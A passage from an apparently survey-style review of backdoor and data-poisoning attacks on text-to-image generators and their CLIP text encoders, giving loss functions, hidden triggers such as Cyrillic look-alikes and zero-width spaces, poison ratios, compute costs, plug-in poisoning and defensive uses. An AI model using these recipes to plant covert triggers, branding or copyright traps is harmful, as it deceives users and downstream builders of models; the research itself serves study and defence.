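Here $v$ and $w$ are ordinary captions from two separate batches $X$ and $X'$, $v\oplus\tau$ is a caption with the trigger $\tau$ inserted, and $y_\tau$ is the text the attacker wants the generator to follow. The distance $d$ is the negative cosine similarity, which is lowest when two vectors point in the same direction. The weight $\beta$ sets how much the backdoor counts.

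Suppose the target text is "A photo of Rick Astley dancing". The backdoor loss trains the student to turn a boat caption containing a Cyrillic о into the same vectors that the teacher produces for the target text. The denoiser then receives the vectors it would get if the user had typed the target text, so it draws Astley even though its own weights haven't changed. The utility loss keeps the student's vectors for ordinary captions close to the teacher's.

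This training uses no pictures. The attacker needs a copy of the encoder and a collection of English captions, but doesn't need the encoder's original training data or any knowledge of the generator in which the victim will install it.

The method can replace the whole prompt or change part of it. In a target prompt attack, the attacker's fixed text overrides whatever the user wrote. During training, the trigger replaces every Latin o in the caption. In a target attribute attack, the trigger replaces a single letter, and the teacher receives the same caption with the affected word swapped for an attribute such as "black and white photo". The student therefore learns to change one aspect and keep the rest. For example, adding a keyword with a Cyrillic а to a prompt could turn the picture black and white without changing its subject. Struppek and colleagues also used the ordinary word "male"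 as a trigger for additional attributes, which would bias pictures of men without an obvious sign of tampering.

They tested the method on Stable Diffusion v1.4 and varied the loss to see what each part contributed. The table shows averages over five encoders, each with one target prompt. The first column of figures compares the student's vectors for triggered prompts with the teacher's vectors for the target text. The CLIP score compares the resulting images with the target text. The last column shows whether the encoder still represented ordinary words correctly, measured by how well it could match photographs to the names of the objects in them when paired with CLIP's unaltered image encoder.

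| Encoder | Similarity to target vectors | CLIP score with target text | FID on ordinary prompts | Photographs matched correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.22 | 0.303 | 17.05 | 69.8% |
| $\beta = 0$ (no backdoor loss) | 0.26 | 0.157 | 17.68 | 69.1% |
| $\beta = 0.1$ (standard setting) | 0.89 | 0.308 | 17.54 | 69.2% |
| $\beta = 1$ | 0.93 | 0.315 | 16.85 | 69.0% |
| $\beta = 10$ | 0.76 | 0.321 | 140.91 | 8.8% |
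| No utility loss | 0.99 | 0.291 | 155.49 | 2.2% |

The clean encoder's CLIP score comes from images generated from the target texts themselves. At the standard setting, the triggered images scored slightly higher, so a Cyrillic letter in an unrelated prompt worked about as well as typing the attacker's text. The FID rose by half a point, but it rose slightly more when $\beta$ was zero and the encoder had no backdoor, so the small loss of quality seems to come from the additional training, not from the backdoor. Without the utility loss, the encoder learned the backdoor almost perfectly but became useless for everything else.

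The choice of trigger made little difference. Greek, Korean and Armenian look-alikes gave nearly the same results as the Cyrillic letter, and emojis worked too. Using more than 3,200 triggered captions over the whole training run brought no further improvement.

One encoder can also hold many backdoors. Struppek and colleagues planted up to 32, each with its own trigger. With target prompt attacks, the triggered vectors moved somewhat further from their targets as the number of backdoors grew, but the images still matched the attackers' texts. A backdoored encoder can also affect software that the attacker has never seen. The researchers put an encoder with 32 backdoors into a program that searches the 5 billion captioned images of the LAION-5B collection. Changing one letter in a query for an oil painting of a boat retrieved pictures close to the various target texts.

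The attack sometimes left traces of the original prompt in the picture, and the attacker then had to replace several letters to remove them. It also sometimes failed to add attributes to people with a distinctive appearance, such as the actor Steve Carell. An encoder can only change the instructions sent to the denoiser, so a backdoor will fail if it targets content the denoiser has never learned to draw.

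### Retraining the denoiser

Zhai and colleagues avoided this limit by training the denoiser and leaving the text encoder unchanged. Their method, BadT2I, can make the generator add a specific patch of pixels that no prompt would describe precisely enough. They usually trigger it with a zero-width space at the start of the prompt. This character is invisible, but the text encoder still receives it as a token.

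They built three kinds of backdoor. The pixel backdoor puts a patch 128 pixels wide in the upper left corner of the image. To plant it, they pasted the patch onto training images, added the trigger to the captions and trained with the normal denoising loss. The style backdoor changes the style of the image, for example to watercolour, and the object backdoor replaces one object with another. They trained both of these using a frozen copy of the original denoiser, $\hat\epsilon$, as a teacher.

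For the object backdoor that turns dogs into cats, the loss is

$$
L_{object} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t^{cat},\,t,\,c_{\tau,dog})-\hat\epsilon(z_t^{cat},\,t,\,c_{cat})\big\rVert_2^2\Big]
$$

Suppose an attacker has a photograph of a cat on a sofa with an accurate caption. The attacker adds noise to the photograph's latent representation, producing $z_t^{cat}$, and gives it to both the teacher and the denoiser under attack. The teacher also receives $c_{cat}$, the vectors for the true caption. The denoiser under attack receives $c_{\tau,dog}$, the vectors for the same caption with "cat" changed to "dog" and the trigger added. Training then reduces the difference between their noise predictions. After enough such examples, the attacked denoiser responds to the trigger and the word "dog" as the teacher responds to "cat".

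A regularisation term protects the ordinary meaning of "dog". It uses photographs of dogs with their true captions, and penalises any difference from the teacher:

$$
L_{reg} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t^{dog},\,t,\,c_{dog})-\hat\epsilon(z_t^{dog},\,t,\,c_{dog})\big\rVert_2^2\Big]
$$

The full loss is $\lambda L_{object}+(1-\lambda)L_{reg}$, with $\lambda$ set to 0.5. The two situations differ only in the trigger, so the denoiser has to associate the change with the trigger rather than the word "dog".

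The teacher also reduces the amount of data required. Zhai and colleagues used 250 captioned images of each object. A denoiser that learned to generate cats from only 250 photographs might reproduce them too closely. Training it to match the teacher's predictions instead passes on what the original model learned from its much larger training set.

The style backdoor works similarly. The teacher receives a caption with a phrase such as "watercolor painting" added, and the attacked denoiser receives the same caption with only the trigger added. For the pixel and style backdoors, the regularisation term uses ordinary captioned images of any subject.

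Zhai and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v1.4 in batches of 16 images, using 2,000 steps to plant each pixel backdoor and 8,000 steps for each of the others. The 2,000-step runs took less than two hours on four A100 GPUs. The table gives their results.

| Backdoor | Effect of the trigger | Attack success rate | FID on ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | n/a | 12.97 |
| Pixel | Landscape in the corner | 97.8% | 13.00 |
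| Pixel | Drawn face in the corner | 88.5% | 13.30 |
| Pixel | Letter M in the corner | 98.8% | 13.44 |
| Object | Dog becomes cat | 65.8% | 12.75 |
| Object | Motorbike becomes bicycle | 73.0% | 12.95 |
| Style | Black-and-white photograph | 75.7% | 13.16 |
| Style | Watercolour | 60.1% | 13.25 |
| Style | Oil painting | 64.9% | 13.16 |

The FID never rose by more than half a point, and it fell slightly for both object backdoors.

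The classifiers used to measure these success rates were more than 95% accurate for patches and styles and more than 90% accurate for objects, so their errors can't explain the whole gap between the pixel backdoors and the others. Zhai and colleagues conclude that the denoiser learns a fixed arrangement of pixels faster than a change of meaning. This is plausible because a patch looks the same in every picture, while a cat has to fit the scene described by the rest of the prompt.

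Zhai and colleagues used the cross-attention layers to map the trigger's influence on each region of the picture, which gives some evidence of what the model had learned. The pixel backdoor's trigger had the most influence where the patch appeared. The object backdoor's trigger had the most influence around the nose, whiskers and ears, which distinguish a cat from a dog, and the style backdoor's trigger influenced the whole image. The object backdoor even turned a "puppy" into a kitten, although "puppy" had not appeared in its training captions.

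The regularisation term improved the pixel backdoor at every setting the researchers tried. Compared with plain training on poisoned data, it gave a lower FID on ordinary prompts and a more accurate patch on triggered ones. It also helped them use the everyday phrase "I love diffusion" as a trigger, after they changed its training captions so that parts of the phrase alone would not set off the backdoor.

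Zhai and colleagues also planted a pixel, an object and a style backdoor in the same model, with the rare letter strings "alz", "zshq" and "sks" as triggers. The landscape patch appeared 98.1% of the time, dogs became cats 61.8% of the time, and pictures turned black and white 72.9% of the time. These rates are within four percentage points of the rates for backdoors planted in separate models, and the FID was 13.49. However, the combined model was trained on twice as many images per step, so the test doesn't establish that more backdoors can be added without weakening them or reducing image quality.

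### What further training does to the backdoor

Zhai and colleagues tested whether a user's own fine-tuning removes a backdoor. They planted the landscape patch with 4,000 steps of training, then continued training the model on ordinary captioned images. After 10,000 more steps, the backdoor still worked, and the mean squared error between the patch in the output and the attacker's patch was only 0.068.

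They repeated the test with the trigger added to some of the new captions, whose images had no patch. When the trigger appeared at random positions, the backdoor weakened gradually. When it appeared at the start of the caption, where they had put it to plant the backdoor, the error quickly rose to that of a clean model. Training on captions that began with the trigger removed the link the denoiser had learned between the trigger in that position and the patch. A user can't do this deliberately without knowing the trigger and its position.

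The test covered only the pixel backdoor, the most reliable of the three. The additional training used images from the same subset of LAION that Zhai and colleagues had used to plant the backdoor. Fine-tuning the model on a few dozen drawings, as a user might, would change its weights differently. We can therefore infer little from the experiment about how long the dog-to-cat backdoor would last after such fine-tuning.

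### Everyday words as triggers

A secret character makes a backdoor hard to find, but the attacker has to get it into a user's prompt. *BAGM* (Vice, Akhtar and colleagues, 2023) instead uses words that people already type. It describes a scenario in which a fast-food company pays the supplier of an image generator to show its branding whenever a prompt contains "burger". In the experiments, "burger" triggered McDonald's branding, "coffee" triggered Starbucks and "drink" triggered Coca-Cola. Users who ask for a cup of coffee get a picture of one with a logo on it, so they may never suspect that the model has been tampered with.

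Vice and colleagues attacked each stage of the generator separately. The attack on the tokeniser changes no neural network. A few lines of code look for the trigger word's token number and either add the brand's token numbers or replace it with them. Anyone who reads the code can find these lines, but few users inspect the code in a software package. To attack the text encoder and the denoiser, they fine-tuned each one on 250 pictures of each branded product, with captions that used the ordinary words.

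They tested these attacks on the generators Stable Diffusion, Kandinsky and DeepFloyd-IF, using natural captions as prompts. In each table cell, the left figure is the share of images that a CLIP classifier assigned to the brand, and the right figure is the share for which an automatic captioning model named the brand.

| Component attacked | Stable Diffusion | Kandinsky | DeepFloyd-IF |
|---|---|---|---|
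| Tokeniser | 47% / 12% | 70% / 20% | 88% / 34% |
| Text encoder | 88% / 39% | 69% / 25% | 71% / 17% |
| Denoiser | 76% / 25% | 60% / 29% | 67% / 8% |

The classifier probably overstates the effect, because it also detected a brand in about one in seven images from the unaltered model. Its rate for the text encoder of Stable Diffusion was 88%, about six times as high. The captioning model probably understates the effect, because it can correctly describe a Starbucks cup as "a cup of coffee on a table" without mentioning the brand. The true share of images with visible branding may lie anywhere between the two figures.

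On DeepFloyd-IF, the simple change to the tokeniser worked better than either form of retraining. Vice and colleagues infer that the generator had already learned these brands from its original training data. In that case, the attacker only had to secretly add the brand name to the user's prompt.

Every user who types "coffee" triggers this backdoor, so its effect is close to that of a concept attack. However, the attacker still needs to supply the altered model or the software around it.

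### Training a small part of the denoiser

Retraining a whole denoiser takes more memory than most home computers have. Wu, Pan and colleagues (2025) found in *BadBlocks* that an attacker can add a backdoor while leaving nearly all of the denoiser unchanged. Stable Diffusion's denoiser shrinks the representation of the image, then enlarges it in a series of upsampling blocks. The researchers trained only selected layers in these blocks, which hold 18 million of the generator's 1,066 million parameters. They used the ordinary denoising loss on a mixture of clean and poisoned examples.

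The attack reached a success rate of 99.8% on Stable Diffusion v2.1 and 99.97% on Realistic Vision v4.0, and the FID of both models improved slightly. It needed 5.6 gigabytes of graphics memory and took 1.4 hours to pass over 20,000 samples on an A40 GPU, while BadT2I needed 18.5 gigabytes and took 7.5 hours. The researchers also ran the attack successfully on an RTX 3060, a consumer graphics card.

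Some of the comparisons Wu and colleagues make with older methods are harder to accept. They report that the text-encoder attack by Struppek and colleagues took 3.2 hours for 20,000 samples, but Struppek and colleagues had processed about 19,000 captions in 100 seconds on an older V100 GPU. That attack handles only short texts, which should not take hours, so the two measurements can hardly describe the same procedure. Wu and colleagues also report that retraining the whole denoiser of Stable Diffusion v1.5 worsened the FID by 73%, against about 4% for their own attack. Zhai and colleagues had retrained a whole denoiser with hardly any change in FID, although they used a regularisation term and different training settings. The low memory requirement of Wu and colleagues' attack is easier to explain, because training fewer weights requires storing less information.

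The success rates also measure different tasks. Wu and colleagues measured how closely the triggered output resembled the attacker's target picture, while Vice and colleagues looked for branding on an otherwise suitable picture. Zhai and colleagues reached 98.8% with a fixed patch, but only 65.8% when a cat had to appear in whatever scene the prompt described. When Vice and colleagues compared their work with five earlier methods, they found pixel error, CLIP scores and several versions of attack success rate in use, and called for common standards.

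### A new word with a built-in ban

The same technique can restrict what other people do with a model. Struppek and colleagues taught a text encoder to treat words associated with nudity as blank. This suppressed explicit pictures for prompts with those words, though a prompt about taking a shower could still produce them. Anyone can also undo the change by reinstalling the original encoder.

In *Backdooring Textual Inversion for Concept Censorship*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) put the restriction into a file that the user wants. Textual inversion teaches a generator a new subject from a handful of pictures. It leaves the model frozen and searches for one new word vector, called a pseudo-word, that makes the model draw the subject. The owner can publish this vector as a file of a few kilobytes for other people to use in their prompts. Someone could misuse it, for example by downloading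 a pseudo-word for the Eiffel Tower and generating a picture of the tower on fire to support a false report.

To prevent this, the owner trains the vector $v$ for two purposes at once:

$$
v_* = \arg\min_v\Big[\,\ell\big(y(v),\,x\big)+\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell\big(y(v)\oplus\tau_i,\;x_i\big)\Big]
$$

Here, $\ell$ is the usual denoising loss, $y(v)$ is a caption containing the pseudo-word, and $x$ is a picture of the subject. The triggers $\tau_1$ to $\tau_N$ are the words that the owner wants to ban, and each has an unrelated target picture $x_i$. After training, the pseudo-word alone produces the Eiffel Tower, but a user who adds the banned phrase "on fire" triggers the backdoor and gets a red teapot.

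Wu and colleagues tested bans on deceptive, sexual, illegal and shocking content, using one banned phrase for each. People inspected the images generated from prompts containing the banned phrase. With the backdoored pseudo-words, 99% to 100% of the images did not show the banned combination, compared with 2% to 23% with ordinary pseudo-words. For permitted prompts, the CLIP similarity between the generated images and the original subject fell by only 0.03 to 0.05. The ban did not depend on exact wording, since "fire" alone activated the ban on "on fire" 99.5% of the time.

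A single word vector has little room for extra content. When Wu and colleagues banned three words and gave each its own target picture, the protection rate was still 99%, but the target pictures blended together, and an alarm clock came out shaped like a teapot. They expect only a short list of bans to fit. The protection also assumes that abusers can't make a pseudo-word themselves. For a famous building, anyone with a few photographs and a suitable computer could train one without the ban.

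### Plug-ins that people combine

Most users who customise Stable Diffusion today do so with LoRA plug-ins. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves the original weights $W$ in place and adds a correction made from two much smaller matrices:

$$W' = W + \alpha BA$$

$B$ has as many rows as $W$, and $A$ has as many columns as $W$, but the dimension that $B$ and $A$ share can be very small. This keeps the file to between 2 and 200 megabytes. The user sets the plug-in's strength with $\alpha$ and can add several plug-ins to one model.

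*Customization under Fire* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies how an attacker could exploit sites such as Civitai and Liblib, where people share plug-ins for image generators. Users choose plug-ins by their preview pictures and download counts, merge them and upload the results. The attacker picks a popular paid plug-in and offers a free version that looks equally good but contains a hidden function. In one form of the attack, common words in the prompt trigger propaganda or advertising. In the other, a secret key in the prompt unlocks harmful pictures that the plug-in otherwise never produces.

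Merging makes this harder than backdooring a complete model. The attacker doesn't know which base model the user will choose, what value of $\alpha$ they will set, or which other plug-ins will alter the same weights. The researchers therefore used adversarial training to prepare the hidden function for such changes. They report that the attack had a success rate close to 100% on both sites and that neither site detected it. They also say that the function still worked after users' typical remixing steps had been applied more than five times.

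If that holds outside the researchers' own tests, people who merge and share a poisoned plug-in will spread the backdoor without knowing it. The attacker has to make a plug-in that many people want to download, but doesn't need a large computer or access to anyone else's training data.

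## Can a backdoor be planted by someone who controls only training data?

Someone who can only add captioned images to another person's training set can plant certain backdoors in a text-to-image model, although the experiments that show this used small training sets. Almost every backdoor described so far requires the attacker to train part of the model, which has encouraged the overly strong view that backdoors need control of the training, whereas concept attacks need only data.

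Pan, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *From Trojan Horses to Castle Walls*, compared what five earlier attacks on diffusion models changed. All five changed both the training data and the loss. BadDiffusion, TrojDiff and VillanDiffusion also changed the starting noise or the sampler. These changes are necessary for a trigger in the noise but not for one in the prompt, because an attacker who writes captions can connect words with pictures while the trainer uses the ordinary loss.

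### Stickers and false captions

Pan and colleagues adapted Gu and colleagues' traffic-sign attack to image generators. They chose one class, such as garbage trucks, and left its pictures unchanged. They took a share $p$ of the pictures from all the other classes, added a small black-and-white square to each, and changed the caption to "A photo of a garbage truck". Another version blended a faint picture of Hello Kitty into the whole image instead. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v1.4 for 50 passes on ImageNette, which has photographs from ten classes, and separately on Caltech15, which has 3,000 photographs from 15 classes. They also trained a small diffusion model from scratch on CIFAR-10. They always used the ordinary denoising loss.

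The table shows the results for ImageNette with the square and $p$ = 10%. The researchers generated 1,000 images from the garbage-truck prompt and sorted them with trained classifiers.

| Content of the image | Share |
|---|---|
| Wrong object, with the square | 54.0% |
| Garbage truck, with the square | 19.4% |
| Wrong object, without the square | 0.5% |
| Garbage truck, without the square | 26.1% |

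On prompts about the other classes, the poisoned model had an FID of 22.88, compared with 22.91 for a model fine-tuned on clean data. The model trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 also produced both wrong objects and correct objects with the square.

The attacker's share of the relevant data was much larger than 10%. If the ten classes are equally large, the nine other classes together supply nearly as many false trucks as there are real ones:

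$$p_t=\frac{p\,N_{other}}{p\,N_{other}+N_{target}}=\frac{0.1\times 9}{0.1\times 9+1}\approx 47\%$$

Here $N_{other}$ and $N_{target}$ are the numbers of pictures outside and inside the attacked class, and $p_t$ is the share of poisoned pictures among all those with the garbage-truck caption. Nearly half of the pictures with that caption showed something other than a garbage truck, so it is unsurprising that half of the generated images did too.

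The trucks with squares are more surprising, because no real truck in the training set had one. The denoiser had learned the square as a separate feature of the caption and combined it with the correct object. As a result, 73.4% of the generated images contained the square, compared with about 47% of the training images with that caption. Pan and colleagues call this increase trigger amplification. It grew when they raised the guidance weight, which sets how much the software exaggerates the prompt's influence.

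The amount of poison also changed the kind of damage. At 1%, most of the images with the square still showed the right object. From about 5%, wrong objects became more common. At 5%, they made up 33.8% of the images, while correct trucks with the square made up 16.4%.

Whether Pan and colleagues' attack is a backdoor depends on the definition. By the definitions used here, it is a concept attack, because the square appears only in the output and anyone who asks for a garbage truck sets it off. In Gu and colleagues' attack, the sticker is in the picture given to the classifier and causes the error. *BackdoorDM* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for backdoors in diffusion models, nevertheless lists Pan and colleagues' attack beside Zhai and colleagues' pixel backdoor. It groups them because both put a patch on the generated image, although only the pixel backdoor needs a secret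 signal in the prompt.

The experiment does show that the ordinary loss can attach a chosen patch to a chosen caption. To measure how much an attacker gains by controlling the loss, Pan and colleagues used 500 pictures of cats and dogs to compare their attack with BadT2I, which adds a text trigger and changes the training objective. At a poisoning rate of 50%, the data-only attack produced the wrong animal with the patch in 53.2% of images, and BadT2I did so in 58.4%. The FID was 15.2 for the data-only attack and 13.1 for BadT2I. Controlling the loss therefore made the attack modestly more successful and improved image quality.

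Changing the object required false captions. When Pan and colleagues used clean-label poison, which combined correct captions with perturbations, the square still appeared in the generated images, but the objects were always correct. The perturbations had little effect on the denoiser because they were designed to raise a classifier's loss.

### How a poisoned generator can protect a classifier

Pan and colleagues' paper also describes a defensive use of the same effects, the "castle walls" of its title. Suppose a company wants to train an image classifier on a collection that may contain stickers and false labels. It can fine-tune a generator on the collection and then train the classifier on generated images. If the collection contains little poison, most generated images with the square match their labels. On ImageNette with 1% poison, this reduced the attack's success rate on the classifier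 from 87.1% to 0.65%, but it also reduced accuracy on ordinary images from 99.4% to 96.9%.

With 5% poison, the attack still succeeded 55.6% of the time, because the generator now drew many wrong objects. The method was also less effective on Caltech15 with the Hello Kitty trigger, where the success rate at 1% poison fell only from 83.0% to 47.7%.

Trigger amplification can also make poison easier to detect. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, a detector called Cognitive Distillation scored 0.56 on ImageNette training images with 5% Hello Kitty poison and 0.77 on images from the poisoned generator. But in some other tests, detectors' scores rose by as little as 0.001.

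A diffusion model can also classify a picture by adding noise to it and picking the class for which the model predicts that noise best. On CIFAR-10 with 1% poison, the trigger misled this classifier 62.4% of the time, against 99.4% for an ordinary network. With 5% poison, the advantage nearly disappeared, at 97.0% against 100%. Pan and colleagues made the diffusion classifier more resistant by ignoring the largest 10% of its prediction errors, which tend to occur around the square trigger. This lowered its rates to 13.6% with 1% poison and 39.0% with 5%, but reduced accuracy by about three percentage points.

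### A handful of mismatched pictures

When somebody personalises a generator, a few mislabelled pictures can make up most of the training data. Huang, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Personalization as a Shortcut for Few-Shot Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, paired four to six photographs of one object with a phrase for another, such as photographs of a particular dog with a made-up word followed by "car". They tested this with textual inversion and with DreamBooth, which retrains the denoiser on pictures of the new subject.

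With textual inversion, the trigger phrase produced the attacker's object 99.3% of the time on average, and ordinary prompts still worked. With DreamBooth, success ranged from 44% to 100% depending on the pair of objects, and ordinary prompts worked less well. After the DreamBooth attacks, the share of images in which CLIP recognised the prompted object fell from 98% to 9% for backpacks and from 100% to 43% for dogs. DreamBooth changes weights that the model uses for every prompt, whereas textual inversion leaves the denoiser unchanged and adds a vector that ordinary prompts don't use.

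Huang and colleagues assume that the attacker fully controls the training and then publishes the model, so their attack isn't data-only. But both methods keep their usual loss, so someone who slipped the same pictures into another person's personalisation set could in principle have the same effect.

One of their experiments roughly indicates how many pictures this would take. Each training set contained six pictures, of which between one and six showed the attacker's dog and the rest showed cars. With textual inversion, two pictures of the dog gave a success rate of 1%, three gave 75% and six gave 100%. DreamBooth needed more pictures, reaching 15% with five and 77% with six. When the researchers used refrigerators instead of cars, DreamBooth reached 60% with three pictures of the dog and 100% with four.

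An outsider would therefore have to supply at least half of the set. Someone with only six pictures is likely to look at them, and will expect the new word to produce the subject they chose. Huang and colleagues' least conspicuous trigger, the ordinary phrase "beautiful car", is even harder for an outsider to plant, because they made it work by adding the whole phrase to the tokeniser's dictionary as a new entry, which nobody can do by contributing pictures.

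### Truthful captions that add up to a hidden picture

*The Stronger the Diffusion Model, the Easier the Backdoor* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) presents an attack designed for someone with no access to the training process. The attacker owns the copyright to an image and wants a company's generator to reproduce it so that they can sue the company. They know where the company gets its fine-tuning data and can add captioned pictures to that source. The copyrighted image can't be among those pictures, because the company might recognise it and because a copy supplied by its owner would weaken the lawsuit.

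The attacker therefore breaks the image into parts. Suppose it shows a fox in a striped scarf beside a crooked lamp post. A language model that can read images describes each element in a short phrase. A segmentation program cuts each element out of the image, and another language model writes new captions that include the element's phrase. An inpainting model, which fills in missing regions of a picture, then paints a new scene around the element. One poison sample might show the scarf on a snowman and another the lamp post on a beach, each with an accurate caption. Stable Diffusion learns from these samples to draw the element that each phrase describes. When the attacker enters a prompt containing all the phrases, the model puts the elements back together.

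Wang and colleagues state the attacker's aim as two conditions:

$$F\big(\tilde M(y^t),\,x^t\big)>0.5 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \max_{x\in\tilde D}F(x,\,x^t)<\tau$$

$F$ is the similarity of two images according to SSCD, a model trained to detect copies. Given the trigger prompt $y^t$, the poisoned model $\tilde M$ must produce an image whose similarity to the protected image $x^t$ exceeds 0.5, which earlier studies treat as a sign of possible infringement. No poison sample $x$ in the set $\tilde D$ may have a similarity to $x^t$ above a limit $\tau$. The researchers set $\tau$ no higher than the similarity between $x^t$ and the clean image most like it, and regenerated any poison sample that exceeded the limit.

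This is a trigger backdoor, although the trigger is ordinary language. It is also clean-label in a strong sense, since every caption is true and the pictures need no hidden perturbation. A filter that removes mismatched image-caption pairs should therefore keep the poisoned ones.

Wang and colleagues tested the attack by fine-tuning Stable Diffusion v1.4, with 20 different protected images in each of two settings. In the first, the protected images and 842 clean images came from a collection of Pokémon pictures. With 5% poison, the trigger prompt produced an infringing image 9.1% of the time, and with 15% it did so 37.3% of the time. The second setting used protected images made with the generator Midjourney and 3,000 clean images from the web, and the rates were 17.1% and 55.2%.

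They then varied the number of clean images while keeping the poison fixed at an average of 118 samples. In a separate test, they used only part of the poison with 10,000 clean images. The table combines the results of both tests, ordered by the share of poison.

| Poison samples | Clean images | Share of poison | Infringing outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 118 | 5,000 | 2.34% | 25.17% |
| 118 | 10,000 | 1.19% | 15.67% |
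| 59 | 10,000 | 0.60% | 6.87% |
| 118 | 30,000 | 0.40% | 4.62% |
| 36 | 10,000 | 0.36% | 3.73% |
| 118 | 60,000 | 0.20% | 1.13% |
| 6 | 10,000 | 0.06% | 0.00% |

In every row, the success rate was lower when poisoned samples made up a smaller share of the data, however the researchers changed that share. The number of poisoned samples matters much less. The attack did only slightly better with 118 poisoned samples among 30,000 clean images than with 36 among 10,000. An attacker therefore seems to need proportionally more poisoned samples for a larger dataset.

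A success rate of 1.13% may still be enough for this attacker, who can run the prompt hundreds of times and needs just one infringing image for the lawsuit. It would not help much if someone wanted the backdoor to work reliably.

Wang and colleagues base the claim in their title on a comparison of five versions of Stable Diffusion. With 10% poison and Midjourney targets, the rate of infringing images rose from 18.1% for version 1.1 to 47.6% for version 1.4, then fell to 45.5% for version 1.5. They attribute the rise to the later models' greater ability to combine several elements in one picture. This explanation fits how the attack works, but the five versions share the same design and differ mainly in how long they were trained, so the comparison can't establish that the trend holds for generators of a different design.

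### Logos that need no trigger

An attacker can also make an image element appear without linking it to any words. *Silent Branding Attack* (Jang, Choi et al., 2025) describes how a company could advertise for free this way. The company takes a popular collection of high-quality images, adds its logo to objects in the images, leaves the captions unchanged and uploads the result to a site such as Hugging Face. Users who fine-tune a generator on this collection then get the logo in the pictures they generate.

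The idea came from a side effect of fine-tuning. The researchers trained SDXL, a larger version of Stable Diffusion, on pictures that all contained the same toy in different places and styles, with captions that never mentioned it. The toy then appeared in every image they generated, even for a prompt about a campfire. The denoiser probably learned the toy as a feature of pictures in general because no word in the captions accounted for it.

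To hide a logo in existing pictures, Jang and colleagues first taught SDXL to draw the logo. They then edited each picture in small steps with the instruction to paste the logo on something, and a detector marked where it appeared. The program restored the rest of the picture and redrew only the marked area in a matching style. They left out pictures where the logo looked unnatural, such as those of smooth snowfields.

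The attack was tested on SDXL with LoRA fine-tuning, using either 3,000 images made with Midjourney or a set of 78 tarot cards. The results are averages over eight invented logos.

| Share of training images with the logo | Outputs with the logo, Midjourney set | Outputs with the logo, tarot set |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 10.5% | 14.3% |
| 50% | 25.6% | 21.3% |
| 100% | 45.0% | 39.7% |

A detector counted the logos, and people agreed with it in 85% of the cases it marked as successful, so the true rates may be somewhat lower. The attack also worked on FLUX, a newer transformer-based generator, where 23.9% of images contained the logo after fine-tuning on a fully poisoned Midjourney set. Fine-tuning on the poisoned data barely affected how well the pictures matched their prompts, with a CLIP score of 0.313, compared with 0.314 for clean data.

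The attacker can realistically reach these shares because they publish the whole collection and decide how much of it to alter. Someone who adds a few pictures to a large dataset probably could not.

Linking the logo to a common word considerably reduced the amount of poison needed. When Jang and colleagues put the logo only on pictures of backpacks, 5% poison was enough to make it appear in 48.5% of the images generated for that word. Adding "4K, high quality" to the captions of the altered pictures gave a similar rate, 45.5%. Many users put such phrases in their prompts, so they would trigger the effect without knowing it. With 1% poison, the rates were only 8.5% and 6.5%.

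The logos can also spread to other models. When the researchers fine-tuned another model on images from a poisoned one, the new model also produced the logo, even though the attacker had no contact with it or its training data.

### Poisoning the text encoder's training data

An attacker may also target the text encoder, which learned from its own image-caption pairs collected from the web. In *ToxicTextCLIP*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied an attacker who adds between one and 10,000 pairs to CLIP's original training data. This attacker knows nothing about the model's design and cannot be sure that the pairs will be collected.

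The attacker pairs a picture of one class with a caption describing another. The backdoor version aims to make any text containing a trigger word or sentence match pictures of the attacker's chosen class, so the captions include that trigger. Yao and colleagues found that captions worked poorly when their background details didn't suit the class they described, so they wrote a program that removes a few words from each caption to isolate the background, ranks the captions by how well this background fits, and generates more captions like the best ones.

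The attack without a trigger succeeded up to 95.8% of the time. With the backdoor, the top result of a triggered search was a picture from the attacker's class in up to 98.7% of cases. The attack also got past three defences designed for CLIP.

These figures measure classification and image search, and can't be used to predict what a generator would draw. When a developer builds a generator on a poisoned encoder, the denoiser learns from its own captioned images what to draw for each text vector. If those captions are truthful, this training can compensate for the encoder's errors. The backdoor should carry over only if the encoder gives captions with the trigger nearly the same vectors as captions about the attacker's class. Struppek and colleagues trained the encoder directly to do this, after the denoiser had been trained on the original vectors.

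### How far the results depend on small training sets

An attacker who controls only training data can make a trigger phrase produce a patch, a logo or a set of picture elements. Hidden characters should also work as triggers if the trainer leaves the captions unchanged, since Zhai and colleagues' patch backdoor did not depend on their additional loss term. The attacker cannot use triggers in the starting noise.

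The largest set used to fine-tune a generator in these experiments contained about 60,000 images, and the smallest contained six. Stable Diffusion's original training used at least 500 million. If the success of Wang and colleagues' attack still depended on the share of poison at that scale, an attacker would need about a million poison samples to reproduce one protected image 1% of the time. Nobody has tested this, and the relationship might change if the trigger phrases rarely appeared in clean captions. Jang and colleagues' result with backpacks suggests it could, since an attack on one word needed far less poison than an attack on all prompts.

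Small sets also let the trainer repeat each picture many times. Pan and colleagues made 50 passes over their data. In Wang and colleagues' tests with 10% poison, the first infringing image appeared after an average of 51 passes on the Pokémon set and 36 on the web images. Repetition seems to strengthen the poison. When Pan and colleagues put the square on pictures that had near-copies in the training set, the share of wrong objects at 5% poison rose from 33.8% to 37.8%. Repetition matters less when the poison is tied to a common word. In Jang and colleagues' test with 5% poison, the logo first appeared on a backpack after six passes.

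However, fine-tuning on a few thousand images is common, and the resulting models circulate widely. This most helps an attacker who publishes a dataset for others to use, because they can choose both the pictures and the captions and put the trigger or logo in as large a share of them as the attack requires.

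## How do mislabelled images corrupt a concept?

An attacker can change what a text-to-image model draws for an ordinary word by adding a few hundred mislabelled pictures to its training data. Shan and colleagues tested this with plain dirty-label poison, such as pictures of cats with captions about dogs, before they built Nightshade, the optimised version.

### The attacker and the poison

The attacker in this threat model wants a general-purpose image generator to produce false images whenever a prompt contains a chosen word for an object or a style. Shan and colleagues assume that the attacker

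- can add a small number of captioned images to the training data;
- can choose both the image and the caption of each poison sample freely;
- has no access to any other part of the training or to the finished model;
- has a copy of an open-source text-to-image model.

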